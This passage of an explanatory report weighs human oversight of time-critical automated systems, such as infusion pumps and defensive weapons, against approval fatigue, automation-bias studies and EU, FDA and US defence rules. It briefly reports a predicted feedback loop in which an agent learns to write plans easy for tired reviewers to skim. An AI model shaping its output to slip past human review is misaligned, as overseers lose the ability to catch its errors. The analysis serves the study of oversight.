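| Approval of each action | Before every action | Several seconds if a reviewer is waiting, otherwise minutes | The reviewer approves without checking, or answers too late |
| Veto during a waiting period | Between the announcement and the action | About ten seconds if someone is already watching | Nobody looks, and the action goes ahead |
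| Limits set in advance | Before the system starts work | Any | A situation that nobody foresaw |
| Automatic supervisor | While designing and testing the supervisor | Milliseconds for a simple program, seconds for a language model | It misses the same errors as the system it supervises |
| Review afterwards | After the action | Any | The harm has already happened |

With approval, the pump doesn't change the dose until a nurse confirms it, so the nurse is a human in the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the strongest and slowest form of control. The best argument for it is that the nurse may have information the system lacks, for example that a kinked tube is making the pressure reading wrong. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, accepts this argument for narrow tools, where the person only has to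 judge whether the output makes sense in context. A general-purpose model that does the whole analysis is harder to check, because the reviewer may have to redo it.

With a veto, the pump announces the new dose, waits 60 s and then applies it unless the nurse objects. This makes the nurse a human on the loop. No patient waits longer than 60 s, and the nurse has to act only on doses that look wrong. But an overloaded nurse, who would have given an approval late, misses the chance to veto, and the pump applies the dose unchecked. The record also doesn't show whether the nurse agreed with a dose or was out of the room.

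A doctor could instead set a maximum dose and a maximum change per minute, and let the pump act at once within those limits. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends preset limits instead of case-by-case approval when a competent reviewer needs more time than the decision allows. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) combines the two, so that routine actions go ahead within the limits and the system pauses for a person when something unusual happens.

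Defenders of autonomous weapons make a strong case for preset limits. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that human judgement matters most when someone authorises the use of force, before the weapon is deployed. It says the term "loop" wrongly suggests that people control weapons continuously, which isn't true even of conventional ones. A gunner can't call back a shell, for example. The weakness of preset limits is that people have to foresee the situations they will apply to. A preset maximum dose that is safe for most patients could still harm one with a rare heart condition.

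An automatic supervisor checks each situation as it arises. In the hospital, a separate program could monitor the patient's blood pressure and switch the pump to a fixed dose if the pressure leaves a safe range, much like the monitor and backup controller on the warehouse cart. People decide what the program checks and test it with deliberate faults, but they don't review individual doses. Unlike a person, the program checks every dose at machine speed and without fatigue.

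People can review an AI's decisions afterwards without delaying them. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes a proposal by the law scholar Price. Developers would test medical AI with minimal supervision by clinicians before it goes on sale, and experts would then check random samples of its work. Price argues that such systems would depend less on overstretched clinicians and could bring care to more people.

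Random checks can be slow to find a rare error, though. Suppose the pumps make 5,000 changes a day, 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and a doctor checks 1% of them. Each of the five harmful changes a day has a 1% chance of being checked, so on average the doctor finds the first one after 20 days and 100 harmful changes. This arrangement therefore suits errors that do little harm or that staff can reverse.

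### When does a review step stop helping?

Suppose the system makes 1,000 dose changes, 20 of them are wrong, and each wrong change does 50 units of harm. Without review, the total harm is 1,000 units.

A nurse who checks every change will catch some of the errors, but the check does harm in two ways. The nurse wrongly rejects 10 correct changes, which does 20 units of harm each time. Every patient also waits longer for the right dose, which does 0.2 units of harm per minute. If each check takes two minutes from request to answer, the results are:

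| Share of errors the nurse catches | Harm from missed errors | Harm from wrong rejections | Harm from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 200 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| 40% | 600 | 200 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 20% | 800 | 200 | 400 | 1,400 |

Compared with no review, a nurse's review makes patients safer if the nurse catches 80% of the errors, but less safe if the nurse catches only 40%.

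The longest review that still helps follows from setting the harm it prevents equal to the harm it does:

longest useful review = (*e* × *c* × *H* − *r* × *G*) / *h*

Here *e* is the share of changes that are wrong, *c* the share of errors the nurse catches and *H* the harm of each error. *r* is the share of all changes that the nurse wrongly rejects, *G* the harm of each wrong rejection and *h* the harm per minute of delay. For the nurse who catches 80% of errors, the result is (0.02 × 0.8 × 50 − 0.01 × 20) / 0.2, or 3 minutes. If the nurse catches 40%, it is 1 minute. At 20% it is zero, so even an instant review would not help.

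The average time was also three minutes in the earlier queueing example, where one reviewer handled 100 cases an hour. At 110 cases an hour, the average rises to six minutes. Total harm would then be 1,600 units, 60% more than without any review, even though the nurse is as careful as before.

A more accurate system leaves less for the nurse to catch. If a new version made 10 errors instead of 20, the longest useful review would fall from 3 minutes to 1. Experiments show a similar effect even without counting delay. Medical Economics reports on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments with people and AI. It found that combining the two improved results when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person made results worse when the AI alone was better.

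The hospital could also send the nurse only the doubtful cases. Suppose the system marks 100 of the 1,000 changes as uncertain, and these include 15 of the 20 errors. The nurse catches 12 of them and wrongly rejects one correct change. Eight errors remain, so the harm is 400 units from errors, 20 from the wrong rejection and 40 from two-minute delays, or 460 in total. That is much better than reviewing everything, but only because the changes marked as uncertain include most of the errors.

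These calculations assume that harm grows steadily with delay. If instead a patient needs the new dose within 90 seconds to avoid serious injury, the hospital has to know how many reviews take longer than that and what the pump does while it waits.

### How well do reviewers pay attention?

The calculation depends heavily on the share of errors that reviewers catch. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, a group that included 18 medical students in their final year. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in tests, then made its advice worse from one block of ten recordings to the next:

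| Block | Accuracy of the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 0% |

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so they overruled it in 58% of cases, not much more often than if they had tossed a coin. They also lowered accuracy when the AI worked well. In the first block the AI was right 90% of the time, so to score only 81% they must have rejected at least one in ten of its correct answers, while the nurse in the example rejects only about one in a hundred.

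Half of the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. This procedure, which researchers often recommend to make people think for themselves, did not help. In the last block, those who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The first group's original answers had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so the bad advice probably led some of them to abandon correct answers. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI.

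Few participants noticed that the system had become less reliable. Only 12.5% mentioned it unprompted, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked about changes.

The failure was more sudden than most real ones, and the participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. In the last block the researchers also showed a picture of a different heart sound from the one playing as an extra warning sign, which makes that block harder to interpret. Still, the result agrees with an earlier randomised trial of 44 physicians, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Those who received some flawed advice from a language model scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who received only correct advice.

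People who review an AI agent's actions also face a steady stream of requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They argue that people who oversee AI gradually lose the ability to judge its work, because they rarely do the task themselves. They also fear a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write plans that are easy to skim.

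This position paper draws on other studies, and the feedback loop it describes is a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document to judge, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Some evidence from agents is consistent with this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed them.

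None of this evidence shows how fast people can review. Schlicker and colleagues set no time limit and let participants replay each recording as often as they liked, so their experiment shows that people can miss errors even with plenty of time. It didn't measure how many more they would miss with ten seconds per case, though the researchers expect time pressure to make the task harder. Mitchell and colleagues say that agents produce material faster than people can properly review it, but they don't measure how long a proper review takes.

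Many of the remedies they suggest would also slow the reviewer down. A nurse could write down an opinion before seeing the system's advice, or answer a question about what would change that opinion. These steps may be worthwhile for a decision that can wait until the afternoon, but they would make approval even less suitable for the pumps. Their proposal to let agents act alone within set bounds and save people's attention for decisions that need it fits urgent work better.

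Another of their proposals is to plant known errors in the AI's output and record how many the reviewers catch. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends this test for any organisation that relies on human review. For urgent decisions, the planted errors would have to arrive during normal work, at its usual pace. The hospital could then measure both numbers the calculation needs: the share of errors caught and the time each check takes.

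### What do the rules require?

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, override its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The article also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

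*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the original timetable, all the act's rules would have applied by August 2027.

Article 14 sets no response time. It requires oversight to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, but leaves providers and users to work out how much time people need. A stop button that nobody could press in time would do little to serve the article's aim of preventing or minimising risks. For remote biometric identification, the article also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, however long that takes, unless the law exempts police, border or asylum authorities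 from this check as disproportionate.

The FDA's guidance treats lack of time as a reason to regulate software that advises clinicians. US law exempts such software from the rules for medical devices if it meets four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the 2022 guidance denied the exemption to software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion, which concerns supporting a clinician's decision. Critics objected that the law doesn't mention time in that criterion.

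The January 2026 revision removed that passage, but the result for urgent software is the same. Time still counts under the fourth criterion, which requires that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software for a critical, time-sensitive decision doesn't meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to do this. In the March town hall FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials confirmed that they had moved the point about time and still apply it.

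The guidance gives no number of minutes, but in one of its examples, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems can be exempt from device regulation, while one that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours can't. By that standard, a sepsis alert a few hours ahead would probably count as time-critical too. The guidance, which isn't binding, keeps urgent software under the FDA's oversight as a medical device, so that clinicians at the bedside are not the only check on it. It doesn't ban such software or require a person to respond within a certain time. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its worry about automation bias with a single article from 2004.

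The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows a weapon to select and attack targets by itself, under an operator's supervision, to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". In such attacks, missiles arrive too fast, or too many at once, for a person to approve each shot. The 2012 version already allowed such defensive weapons but ruled out selecting people as targets. The 2023 version also limits them to material targets, and exempts them from the senior review it requires for most other autonomous weapons.

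The operator must be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, but the directive doesn't specify how many seconds that allows. As with the pumps, people exercise most of their judgement earlier, when they decide where to switch the system on and what it may shoot at. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive lists many ways such weapons can fail, including software errors, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. During a missile attack, an operator may have only seconds to recognise one of these failures.

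None of the three texts sets a maximum time for a person to respond, but *LAAF* (2026), a framework for organisations that use language models, does. Its procedures for passing a problem to a person specify what triggers the request, who must answer and how quickly.

### Should organisations refuse to automate what nobody can review?

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that organisations adopt AI to save time and attention, but careful review uses up the same time and attention, so they can't have the full benefit of both. If they choose speed and keep the review only as a formality, they end up with what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer lacks the practical ability to judge independently. This may be worse than openly having no review, because managers may leave out other safeguards,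 believing that somebody is checking.

The main reply is that delay and refusal also harm people. A patient whose blood pressure is falling needs a new dose soon, whoever decides it, and a ship's crew has to respond to an incoming missile before it hits.

The scope for human oversight depends largely on what sets the deadline. An organisation can usually extend a deadline it chose itself. Police who have a face match from a camera, for example, can often wait for two officers to compare the pictures before they arrest anyone. If a hazard sets the deadline, people may still be able to change the hazard. The car that had 450 ms to start braking on a main road would have had about 1.8 s at 30 km/h. That is still too short for a remote reviewer to give approval, but it gives a simple automatic supervisor much more time.

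When nobody can extend the deadline, the fair comparison is with what would happen without the AI system. If the hospital refused to use it, nurses would adjust the pumps by hand, and they would make errors and be late too. The hospital is right to refuse if patients would be safer without the system, or if its failures could kill and nobody knows how often it fails. To find out, the hospital needs results from tests in which no reviewer corrects the system. A trial with an alert nurse beside every pump wouldn't show what happens when one nurse is looking after ten pumps.
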